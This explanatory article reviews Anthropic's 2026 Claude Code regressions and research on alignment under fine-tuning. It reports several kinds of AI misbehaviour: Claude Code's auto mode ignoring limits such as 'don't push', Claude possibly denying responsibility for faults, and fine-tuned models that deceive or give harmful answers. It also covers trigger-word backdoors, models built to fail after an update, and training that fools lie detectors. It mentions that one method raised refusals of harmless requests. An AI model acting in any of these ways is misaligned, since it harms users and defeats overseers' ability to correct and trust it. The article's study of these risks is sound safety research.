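The audit's explanation is harder to confirm. It attributes the decline in quality to a reduction in Claude's thinking, and notes that the decline coincided with Anthropic beginning to hide that thinking from users in early March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News that hiding the thinking affected only the display. He said that the lower default effort and a mode introduced on 9 February, in which the model sets how long it thinks, could have reduced thinking.

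By the audit's estimate, thinking had already fallen by two thirds in late February, before Anthropic hid it and before any of the three changes in the April report. Perhaps the February mode did more harm than Anthropic has acknowledged, but the user's work was changing too. Reads per edit dropped from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, before the February mode arrived. In March the user went from running at most three sessions at once to running five to ten or more. The early baseline is also small, with about 1,200 edits compared with about 15,000 in the later period.

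In the audit, a script that caught Claude stopping early or disclaiming responsibility triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. This striking difference is probably an artefact, because the user had added each of the script's phrases after an incident in which Claude tried to stop too soon, so the script was tailored to the bad period.

The audit is good evidence that one heavy user's sessions deteriorated, but it doesn't show why. The word limit can't have caused the symptoms, because Anthropic introduced it two weeks after the data end, and the data include only a week of the reasoning bug. InfoQ nevertheless considers the symptoms a close match for Anthropic's three causes. Finding the cause would have required running the same tasks with each change switched on and off, which only Anthropic could do.

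### How many test questions a small drop requires

Suppose a model solves 80% of its test problems and a change lowers that to 77%. The developers want an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of problems they need for each version is roughly

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{v}{\delta^2} \approx 7.85\,\frac{v}{\delta^2}$$

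Here $\delta$ is the size of the drop and $v$ measures how much random variation affects the comparison. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance.

If each version gets its own random set of problems, $v$ is about $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. With $\delta = 0.03$, the developers need about 2,800 problems per version. (Using 77% instead of 80% to calculate the second version's share of $v$ raises this to about 2,940.) With only 500 problems per version, they would miss the drop almost four times out of five.

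Giving both versions the same problems is far more efficient, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If 10% of the results change, with 6.5% going from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right, then $v = 0.10 - 0.03^2 \approx 0.099$, and about 860 problems are enough.

Anthropic doesn't say which evaluation dropped by 3%, how many problems it contained, or whether the drop was three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. If it was 3% of the earlier score, for example from 80% to 77.6%, detecting it with separate samples would take about 4,500 problems per version. The number of evaluations the engineers ran also matters. If they ran 20 independent ones and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in two models. Withdrawing one instruction was also easy enough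 that Anthropic didn't need to be certain.

A programmer could have detected the reasoning bug without statistics by simulating an hour's idleness, sending three messages and checking whether Claude's reasoning about the first was still there at the third. Anthropic had automated tests, but evidently none that did this. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), had made a similar complaint about the earlier bugs. Hearn saw no proper unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time, and thought Anthropic was relying on more evaluations instead.

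### From lost quality to lost alignment

All three changes in 2026 lowered quality, and they came from the product layer and the system prompt. Neither Anthropic nor Laurenzo showed that Claude had become more willing to deceive people or help them do harm. The closest evidence is the audit's count of 73 cases in which Claude used phrases such as "not caused by my changes" about a fault. If those statements were false, they were failures of honesty. But the script only matched phrases, and another user in the thread under bcherny's comment reported that Claude had correctly identified faults that existed before its changes.

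But the product layer can damage alignment directly. On 1 April Anthropic fixed a fault in Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automatic check, rather than the user, approves the agent's actions. The mode had not respected explicit limits such as "don't push", which tells the agent not to send code to a shared repository. An agent that ignores such a limit is misaligned, even if it writes good code. Anthropic described the fault in one line of the release notes and did not say how long it had lasted.

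A loss of alignment will often be harder to detect than the faults of that spring, because harmful behaviour may be much rarer. If a model deceives its user in one task in 1,000 and an update doubles that rate, the formula gives about 23,500 tasks per version to detect the change. If the rate starts at one in 10,000, detecting the same doubling takes about 235,000. Users are also less likely to report the problem, because those who have been deceived don't know it. When agents work unattended, there may be no one to notice the problem at all.

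Testers can avoid part of this burden by choosing scenarios in which the model is more likely to misbehave. If it deceives people in 10% of them before an update and 20% after, about 200 scenarios per version are enough to detect the increase. But testers can write such scenarios only for misbehaviour they have thought of, and a doubling in these scenarios may not mean a doubling in ordinary use. A safety test of the bare model through the API would also have missed all three changes to Claude Code, which suggests that the scenarios have to run in the public version of the product, with its real prompt, and that some should continue after a long break.

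### The promised remedies

Anthropic promised several changes to its own practice:

- More staff will use exactly the same build of Claude Code as the public.
- Its AI code reviewer will see all the relevant code, and customers will get the improved version.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers will continue to test prompts line by line.
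- Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model.
- Changes that might make the model less capable will get a trial period and a gradual release.

Anthropic also reset subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

These remedies match the faults well, but there is little evidence yet on whether they work. The strongest is the code reviewer's success with the old bug. A Reddit user's experience doesn't confirm Anthropic's diagnosis, although InfoQ's article on the 2026 report treats it as if it did. The user found brevity instructions in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn the word limit, and reported better results after counteracting them. But the phrases the user quotes differ from the withdrawn ones, so they may have been separate instructions, and the better results are one person's impression.

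In 2025, Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Its evaluations still missed all the faults of 2026. But the 2025 promises concerned the servers, which Anthropic could immediately rule out as the cause in 2026, perhaps thanks to the new checks. The 2026 faults were in a part of the product that those checks didn't cover.

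Overlap will remain a problem because Anthropic still releases updates nearly every day. Its changelog lists about 130 more releases between 20 April and 18 September. A change that takes a week to roll out will therefore coincide with about six other releases. To isolate its effect, Anthropic would have to withhold only that change from a random group of users.

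## Experiments on whether safe behaviour survives fine-tuning

Anthropic's 2026 faults were outside Claude's weights, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights. Researchers have studied its effect on alignment mostly by measuring refusals, which are fairly easy to count. They send a model harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and use a second model to judge the answers.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

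Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, going through the data once. They sent each fine-tuned model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 rated every answer for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating.

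| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals weakened unevenly across topics. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others, so a test that covered only violence could have missed much of the damage. Deliberate attacks weakened refusals far more than harmless data did. Ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

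Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. One is catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task overwrites what a network learned before. The other is that helpfulness and refusal conflict, so training for one weakens the other. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes more specifically that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. This would also explain why developers can often recover lost refusals, since most of what the model needs to refuse would still be there.

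### Teaching a new task without losing refusals

Continual learning is the study of how to train a network on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated refusing harmful requests as the earlier task. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on maths problems, film reviews or Python code, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with several continual learning methods.

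Dark Experience Replay (DER) mixes stored safety examples into the new training. For each stored request $x$ it also keeps $z$, the raw scores that the safe model gave to possible next words, and penalises any departure from them:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2$$

The first term measures errors on the new task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old behaviour counts. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) needs no stored examples during the new training. It estimates how much each weight $\theta_i$ matters for the safety task, an importance written $F_i$, and makes it costly to move the important ones:

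$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

A third method, A-GEM, removes from each update the part that would, to a first approximation, increase the average error on stored safety examples. The update may still affect other examples. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) instead keeps the model's internal state on the new data close to that of the safe model.

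| Method | Unsafe answers after maths training | Maths problems solved | Unsafe answers after code training | Code tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews damaged safety much less than fine-tuning on maths or code, leaving 6.2% of answers unsafe. The methods that included safety examples in the fine-tuning worked best, and they needed few of them. DER, for example, used 250 alongside 5,000 maths problems.

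A less visible drawback of DER is that it can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues measured this in a harder test, where a tenth of the new training data was harmful. After maths training with DER, the model gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of harmful requests, compared with 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 1.3%. A pharmacy's chatbot would get many such requests, and its customers might prefer a different balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

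LwF refused only 3% of the harmless requests in that test. But when the harmful share of the training data rose from 10% to 20%, its rate of unsafe answers went from 2.7% to 55.6%, while DER's rose only to 3.5%. The LwF figures need checking because, on all three tasks, Alssum and colleagues report identical rates of unsafe answers with no harmful data and with 10% harmful data, which may be a copying error.

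Adding refusals to the training data had worked less well for Qi and colleagues. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses 31.8% of the time. Including 250 safety examples lowered this to 21.8%, and including 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. DER may do better because it stores the model's raw scores, which carry more information than the text of a refusal. Alssum and colleagues also had the advantage of taking their stored examples from the dataset that had made the model safe. A company's customers don't have that data, and Qi and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's.

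Companies also have to consider storage, privacy and speed when choosing a method. The survey *Beyond Static Models* by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) rates the storage needs of replay as high and notes that keeping old data can raise privacy concerns. Constraints on the weights need little storage. A company can also freeze the original weights and train small added modules, which protects old behaviour well but slows answers slightly.

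### Choosing which examples to train on

A company that has no safety examples could leave out the training examples that do the most damage to safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these can be identified by the size of their gradients, which measures how strongly each example changes the model's weights. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 2.1% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 3,000 examples from Dolly, it answered 18.4% when the examples were those with the largest gradients, 12.7% when they were chosen at random and 5.8% when their gradients were near the median.

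Many of the large-gradient examples asked for very short answers, unlike the long ones an aligned model usually gives. Bach and colleagues think training on these examples pulls the model back towards its state before alignment training. Their comparison of gradient directions supports this only weakly, but the selection method doesn't depend on the explanation being right.

They then trained three models on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered, averaged over the four stages.

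| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Examples with medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection also helped, presumably because the models trained on less data, so only part of the improvement comes from which examples are chosen. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients made the models safer still, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Measuring the gradients adds 51% to the computation, which Bach and colleagues acknowledge may be too much for very large models.

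Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) was unreliable in both studies. It estimates each weight's importance at the values the weights had before fine-tuning, and many small changes to weights that seemed unimportant may together weaken a refusal.

### When abilities carry over but refusals don't

The experiments so far sent harmful requests in ordinary text. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, tested whether models still refuse a harmful request when it has the same meaning but an unfamiliar form. They rewrote text with simple reversible rules, such as swapping letters, and taught eight models to work with the rewritten text, either by fine-tuning or by putting examples in the prompt.

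The clearest result comes from a version of Llama3-8B fine-tuned only on harmless rewritten text. It solved 67.0% of maths problems in ordinary text and 64.3% in rewritten text, so it had learned the new form well. But it gave unsafe answers to 40.3% of harmful requests in rewritten text and only 1.7% in ordinary text, so a developer who ran the usual tests, which use ordinary text, would have found almost nothing wrong.

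GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose even more, from 13.3% to 74.3%, but a tenth of its training examples were harmful, so the result is weaker evidence about updates that use only harmless data. Gemini 3 Flash learned the rewriting from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights, and its rate still rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from zero to 12.0%.

Other aspects of alignment also got worse. Gemini 3 Flash adopted the user's favoured position in 52.0% of sycophancy tests in ordinary text and 68.7% in rewritten text. On questions where the evidence supported no answer, the share of its choices that were stereotyped rose from 2.0% to 15.7%.

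Few customers write in letter codes, and each test used only 100 prompts. The models didn't always stay useful either, since Qwen2.5-7B's maths score fell from 75.0% to 4.7%. But companies do teach models new languages and file formats, and a good score on ordinary tasks in a new format is poor evidence that the model will refuse harmful requests in it.

### Emergent misalignment

Weaker refusals are a problem mainly when someone makes a harmful request, but fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiment that started this line of research, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then advised users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity, in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers use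 the term "emergent misalignment" for misaligned behaviour that narrow training causes well outside its subject.

Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, with training that rewarded cheating on harmless tasks, and even with examples that look innocent individually. But they usually measured it with a few dozen questions or fewer, and a model can look misaligned when fine-tuning has only made it incompetent.

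Domingues and colleagues tried to measure it more carefully. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, then used 3,202 items to test eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data. Comparison models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers probably caused the changes in the other models.

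Their measure compares the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning, $r$, with the rate afterwards, $r'$:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. For example, if deception rises from 50% to 75%, that is half of the possible increase, so $\Delta = 0.5$. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception |
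|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Larger models were not consistently safer. Gemma-4 changed a lot in deception. Its score of 0.425 means a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points, because the models' deception rates were already between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning. On average, though, the two newest models, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8, changed least, which might suggest that developers are getting better at preventing the problem.

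Qwen3.8's near-zero score may be due to the training method. Domingues and colleagues trained small add-ons to the weights instead of all the weights, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers the add-ons didn't change the part that combines information from different words, so a different method might affect the model more. Ministral's high score is also uncertain, because the model lost almost seven points on tests of ability. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs.

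The study also shows that the usual short test, which counts misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, can miss an increase in deception. Its results agreed fairly well with the average over the eight behaviours, but models trained on one set of wrong maths answers scored zero on it even though their deception score had risen by 0.31. A company that relied on the short test could approve an update that made its model more deceptive.

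### Why narrow training spreads, and how repairs can hide it

One explanation is that a model already contains something like a villainous character, learned from its original training text, and that narrow training on bad behaviour strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers the most direct evidence. The paper identifies a small set of directions in the network's internal activity. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking randomly chosen directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the identified activity to a model without harmful fine-tuning made it misaligned.

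Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds for large commercial models, developers could use it to choose test questions for an update before running the update. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes another possible way to spot problems in advance, which is to measure how far a training dataset points in the direction of an undesirable trait and flag suspicious data.

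Some researchers think this happens because the model infers a harmful intention from the training data. Others think it happens because the training procedure finds a broad change more easily than a narrow one. As Domingues and colleagues point out, the two groups have used different data and models to support their explanations, so the evidence doesn't yet show which is right.

Emergent misalignment may be less stable than early reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly made models misaligned and then aligned them again. They reproduced the effect, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage. Most of this rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

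A repair can also appear to work better than it does. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common repairs: diluting the bad data with good data, training on helpful and harmless answers afterwards, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it unasked. All three lowered the overall rate of misalignment, but the models could still behave as badly as unrepaired ones when a prompt had certain cues, such as resembling the original training data. These cues were hard to predict.

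In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when three particular words were present. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer 4.2% of the time without the words and 63.3% of the time with them, so an auditor who didn't know the words could greatly underestimate how harmful it was.

### Static and post-update alignment

An auditor could in principle find a secret trigger phrase by trying enough prompts, but no prompt will reveal a problem that is triggered by the next update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that models with such a problem are possible in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML.

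They start from a set $O$ of undesirable pairs $(x, y)$, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and an answer that gives them. A model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ has static alignment if it never produces any of these answers:

$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x,y) \in O$$

Now let $V$ be some training data and $L$ the loss, which measures the model's errors on it. One step of training moves the weights to

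$$\theta^{+} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; V)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The model has post-update alignment with respect to $V$ if it still avoids every pair in $O$ after this step, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The definition covers only one step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many, so it is a minimum requirement.

The main theorem shows that static alignment does not imply post-update alignment, and that no black-box evaluation can certify post-update alignment, even with unlimited queries. This is because networks with different weights can give identical outputs and still respond differently to training. The theorem holds for any non-empty $O$ and $V$, under mild technical conditions.

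A model with two weights, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, can show this. We train it on one example, with $x = 1$ and target 0, using a step size of 0.1. The loss is half the squared error, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}f^2$, so the gradient is $f w_2$ for $w_1$ and $f w_1$ for $w_2$.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output before the update | 1 | 1 |
| Change in $w_1$ | −0.1 | −0.01 |
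| Change in $w_2$ | −0.1 | −1 |
| New weights | (0.9, 0.9) | (9.99, −0.9) |
| Output after the update | 0.81 | about −8.99 |

Before the update, both models return exactly the number they receive, so a tester could query them forever without finding a difference. For a general step size, the output after the update is

$$1 - \alpha\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \alpha^2$$

The outputs before the update reveal the product of the weights but not the sum of their squares, which is 2 for model A and 100.01 for model B. Suppose only negative outputs are undesirable. Model A's new output is $(1-\alpha)^2$, which is never negative, so the model has post-update alignment. Model B has only static alignment.

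A developer would notice model B's failure at once, because its loss on the training example rises from 0.5 to about 40. A language model's failures could be harder to spot, since its loss on the update data measures ordinary answers rather than refusals.

### Language models built to fail after an update

Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained the fragile and ordinary versions for a single step on harmless data, then repeated their tests of refusals, honesty and privacy. The privacy tests used facts about invented authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table shows the Llama results. The Alpaca examples in it were not used to build the fragile model.

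| | Ordinary model, before → after Alpaca | Fragile model, before | Fragile model, after Alpaca | Fragile model, after maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 97.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% | 9.4% | 92.3% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8% → 57.8% | 54.9% | 8.1% | 54.9% |
| Recovery of "forgotten" facts | 0% → 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy on trivia is an imperfect measure of honesty, because a confused model also gives wrong answers. But Bakman and colleagues built the honesty model to give intentionally false answers after an update, and the examples they print are consistent with that.

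These results show that such models can exist, and the theorem shows that output tests cannot rule them out, but neither shows that such models are common. The ordinary versions were almost unchanged after the same single step, and Bakman and colleagues say they don't know whether this kind of fragility arises in normal training. Milder forms might arise, such as failure after many harmless updates.

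Unlike the two-weight models, the fragile language models differed slightly from the ordinary ones before the update, so a sufficiently thorough test might have caught them. Bakman and colleagues reply that someone who knows the test questions can build a model that passes the test. This is a good reason to keep some questions secret, though secrecy wouldn't help against a model with exactly the same outputs as a safe one.

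Despite the theorem, a company can still test its own model after every update. The theorem is a bigger problem for a company that releases its weights or lets customers fine-tune its models, because other people then make the updates. Such a company could fine-tune a copy before release and test the result, but the trial has to resemble what customers will do. The fragile Llama model would have looked safe after a single step on maths problems, although a step on general instructions ruined its safe behaviour.

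### Certified limits on updates

Inspectors can establish more about a model if they can see its weights as well as its outputs. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) use the weights to calculate in advance which changes are safe. They give each weight a permitted range and prove that the model meets a chosen requirement for every combination of weights within those ranges. Developers can then train the model however they like, as long as they move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

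This would have prevented model B's failure. If $w_1$ stays between 5 and 15 and $w_2$ between 0 and 0.2, the output for $x = 1$ is between 0 and 3, so it can't be negative. The update would move $w_2$ to −0.9, but the limit returns it to 0. The output is then 0, which happens to be the target.

For a real network, the method calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each layer and passes these bounds on to the next. Checking a set of ranges this way takes at most about four times the computation of running the model normally. Finding good ranges takes much longer, because they must be wide enough for the model to learn something new but narrow enough to keep the proof valid.

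Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees on small problems, such as recognising handwritten digits and classifying hate speech. In part of their work on images, they changed only a network's final layer. The bounds become looser as networks grow deeper and wider, because the calculation allows for combinations of values that could never occur together. In a large model, the method may allow almost no change to the early layers. The experiments don't show that anyone could certify a useful update to all the weights of a modern chatbot.

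A certificate also depends on how well its requirement captures what the developers want. The researchers used accuracy on an earlier task, which has a clear definition. "Refuses harmful requests" is harder to turn into a formula, and a proof based on a flawed automatic judge would repeat the judge's mistakes. The requirement also applies to only one distribution of inputs. Developers estimate that distribution from a sample, so the guarantee needs a safety margin. With 1,000 test requests and 95% confidence, the margin is almost four percentage points. If users later send different kinds of requests, the developers have to collect a new sample and recalculate the permitted ranges.

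## Does repeated modification lead to misalignment? The alignment drift hypothesis

Most fine-tuning experiments test one update or a short series, but a company may change a deployed system hundreds of times. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) consider the cumulative effect of many changes. Their alignment drift hypothesis is that an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers select each one for alignment using fixed, unreliable measures.

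The modifications include new memories as well as training. In the post's main scenario, an agent remembers months of work, and its values shift as its memory grows. Developers notice strange behaviour and train it away. Later agents hide their new values, so the developers use lie detectors, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and adjust the training until the detectors no longer find any. Each correction works for a while, but developers never correct agents whose misalignment the detectors miss, so such agents become more common.

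### The argument from entropy

The first premise is that alignment is a very specific state. Clymer and colleagues compare it to a warm pot in a cold room. Heat can be spread around the room in far more ways than it can be concentrated in the pot, so random motion cools the pot. Likewise, only a small share of all possible weights and memories would meet a given standard of alignment, so random changes should usually move a system away from that standard.

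The second premise is that selection is a limited resource. Researchers see a version of this problem when they train a model for too long on a fixed reward signal. The model learns to exploit the signal's flaws, for example by using words such as "wedding" and "family" that happen to score well. Random changes followed by selection also amount to a search for high scores, and a long enough search may find the same flaws.

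Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, turn the comparison with entropy into a theorem about groups of agents that train only on their own outputs. Let $\pi^*$ be the human standard of safety and $\Theta_t$ the agents' weights after round $t$. If no outside information enters the group, then

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the standard. The inequality rules out an increase but allows the amount to stay the same. Wang and colleagues use a further argument, about sampling, to argue that it falls. If a safe behaviour appears in one output in 10,000, a training set of 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and then nothing in that round directly maintains it. The theorem also stops applying once a person grades the agents' answers, because the grades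 bring in outside information. It therefore supports the first part of the hypothesis for closed groups but has little bearing on the second part, in which developers do grade, though imperfectly.

### Hidden misalignment and the counting argument

Clymer and colleagues raise a good objection to their own argument. If developers correct the misalignment they can see, a system can only drift into misalignment that stays hidden. But hidden misalignment is also a specific state, so why would random changes move a system from alignment to hidden misalignment more often than the reverse?

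The usual answer is the counting argument, which holds that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. A model with almost any long-term goal might behave well to avoid correction. Applied to drift, the argument makes three claims:

1. Hidden misalignment takes up a much larger region of the space of possible weights than alignment does, counting only models that do about equally well in training.
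2. Paths connect the two regions without passing through weights that do badly in training. Otherwise, training would push a drifting model back.
3. After many steps of training, a model is more likely to be in a larger region, wherever it started.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the first claim. Suppose each update has a chance $a$ of turning an aligned system into a covertly misaligned one, and a chance $b$ of doing the reverse. In the long run, the chance that the system is misaligned is

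$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If drift towards misalignment is 99 times as likely as drift back, the long-run probability of misalignment is 99%. If both directions are equally likely, it is still 50%, so the objection alone is not very reassuring. A system is much safer if $a$ is so small that the probability never gets close to its long-run value in practice, which could happen if the second claim is false. For example, a model might be unable to fool a lie detector without damaging internal representations that it also needs for writing code. Training would then counteract every step towards fooling the detector.

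Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of the three claims and consider the indirect evidence mixed. Qi and colleagues showed that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and other researchers found that training a model against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. The evidence against the hypothesis includes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose written reasoning seemed mostly benign even though its developers did not train it to be harmless or honest. Most of the misalignment that Clymer and colleagues had seen resembled characters from the training text or habits that training had rewarded, rather than goals that a model had reached by chance. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current agents, though it might describe more powerful ones better.

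Their own experiment was largely inconclusive. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on ordinary instructions and gave it scenarios in which obeying the law conflicted with protecting itself, and its behaviour hardly changed. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, misalignment rose and then fell, whereas steady drift would have kept it rising.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the comparison with heat. It compares real fine-tuning with a mathematical model in which updates are random. Random updates should seldom harm alignment, but real ones often do, sometimes within a few steps, and the harm depends on the task. Drift may therefore be faster than hoped, but harm with a systematic cause should be easier to predict and prevent than harm from random changes.

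An experiment in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) also seems to weaken the objection about hidden misalignment. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that reasons before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers were no worse than those of a copy trained on correct advice. But its internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, and so did its answers when Kaplan switched the reasoning off.

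The model doesn't seem to have planned to hide the shift, because its written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still appeared to hide some of the shift. If drift can stay hidden without such a plan, hidden misalignment may be less of a special case than the objection assumes. However, Kaplan caused the drift deliberately and saw this effect in only one small model.

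### A simulated population of 10,000 agents

Clymer and colleagues built two toy models to explore how fast drift might be. The first simulates 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent has its own chance of drifting per step, and its misalignment, if it occurs, is either always detectable or never detectable. Every step has three stages:

1. Some aligned agents become misaligned, according to their individual chances.
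2. The developers remove all misaligned agents that they can detect.
3. New, aligned agents take their places, with a chance of drifting and a detectability drawn from the values in the current population.

The share of aligned agents fell surprisingly slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Agents that drift quickly tend to show it early, so removing them leaves a more stable population.

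A simplified calculation explains the logarithm. An agent with a chance $q$ of drifting per step remains aligned for $t$ steps with probability of about $e^{-qt}$. If the values of $q$ are evenly spread at the start, their average among the remaining agents after many steps is about

$$\bar q(t) \approx \frac{\int_0^\infty q\,e^{-qt}\,dq}{\int_0^\infty e^{-qt}\,dq} = \frac{1}{t}$$

If a share $u$ of drifting agents escapes detection, the population loses about $u/t$ of its aligned agents at step $t$, and these losses add up to roughly $u \ln t$. With $u = 2\%$, it loses about 4.5% of its aligned agents between steps 10 and 100, and another 4.5% between steps 100 and 1,000.

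The slowdown depends on having some agents that hardly drift. When Clymer and colleagues started with a less favourable mix of agents, more misalignment built up before the population stabilised. In the simplified calculation, if every agent has at least a 1% chance of drifting per step, the loss between steps 100 and 1,000 is about 20% instead of 4.5%.

It is optimistic to assume that replacement agents always start out aligned and that misaligned agents never influence the others, but pessimistic to assume that the developers never improve their detector. The calculation also holds $u$ constant, although undetectable agents should become more common because nobody removes them. The simulation best fits a company that runs many copies of an agent with separate memories. A company with a single model has no population from which to remove misaligned agents, but it can still abandon training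 methods that have led to drift before.

### Training that weakens the detector

The second toy model represents ordinary training with four adjustable numbers: capability, alignment, and the bias and noisiness of a detector that measures alignment. Training rewards capability and a high detector reading. Occasionally it also slightly penalises alignment, to represent a batch of data that happens to make the model less aligned.

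Let $a$ be the model's true alignment and $b$ the detector's bias. Without noise, the detector reads $a + b$, up to a maximum of 1. When the reading drops, training can restore it by raising $a$ or by raising $b$, and the two work equally well. It therefore raises both. In this invented example, each wrong push lowers alignment by 0.02:

| | True alignment | Detector bias | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
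| Start | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
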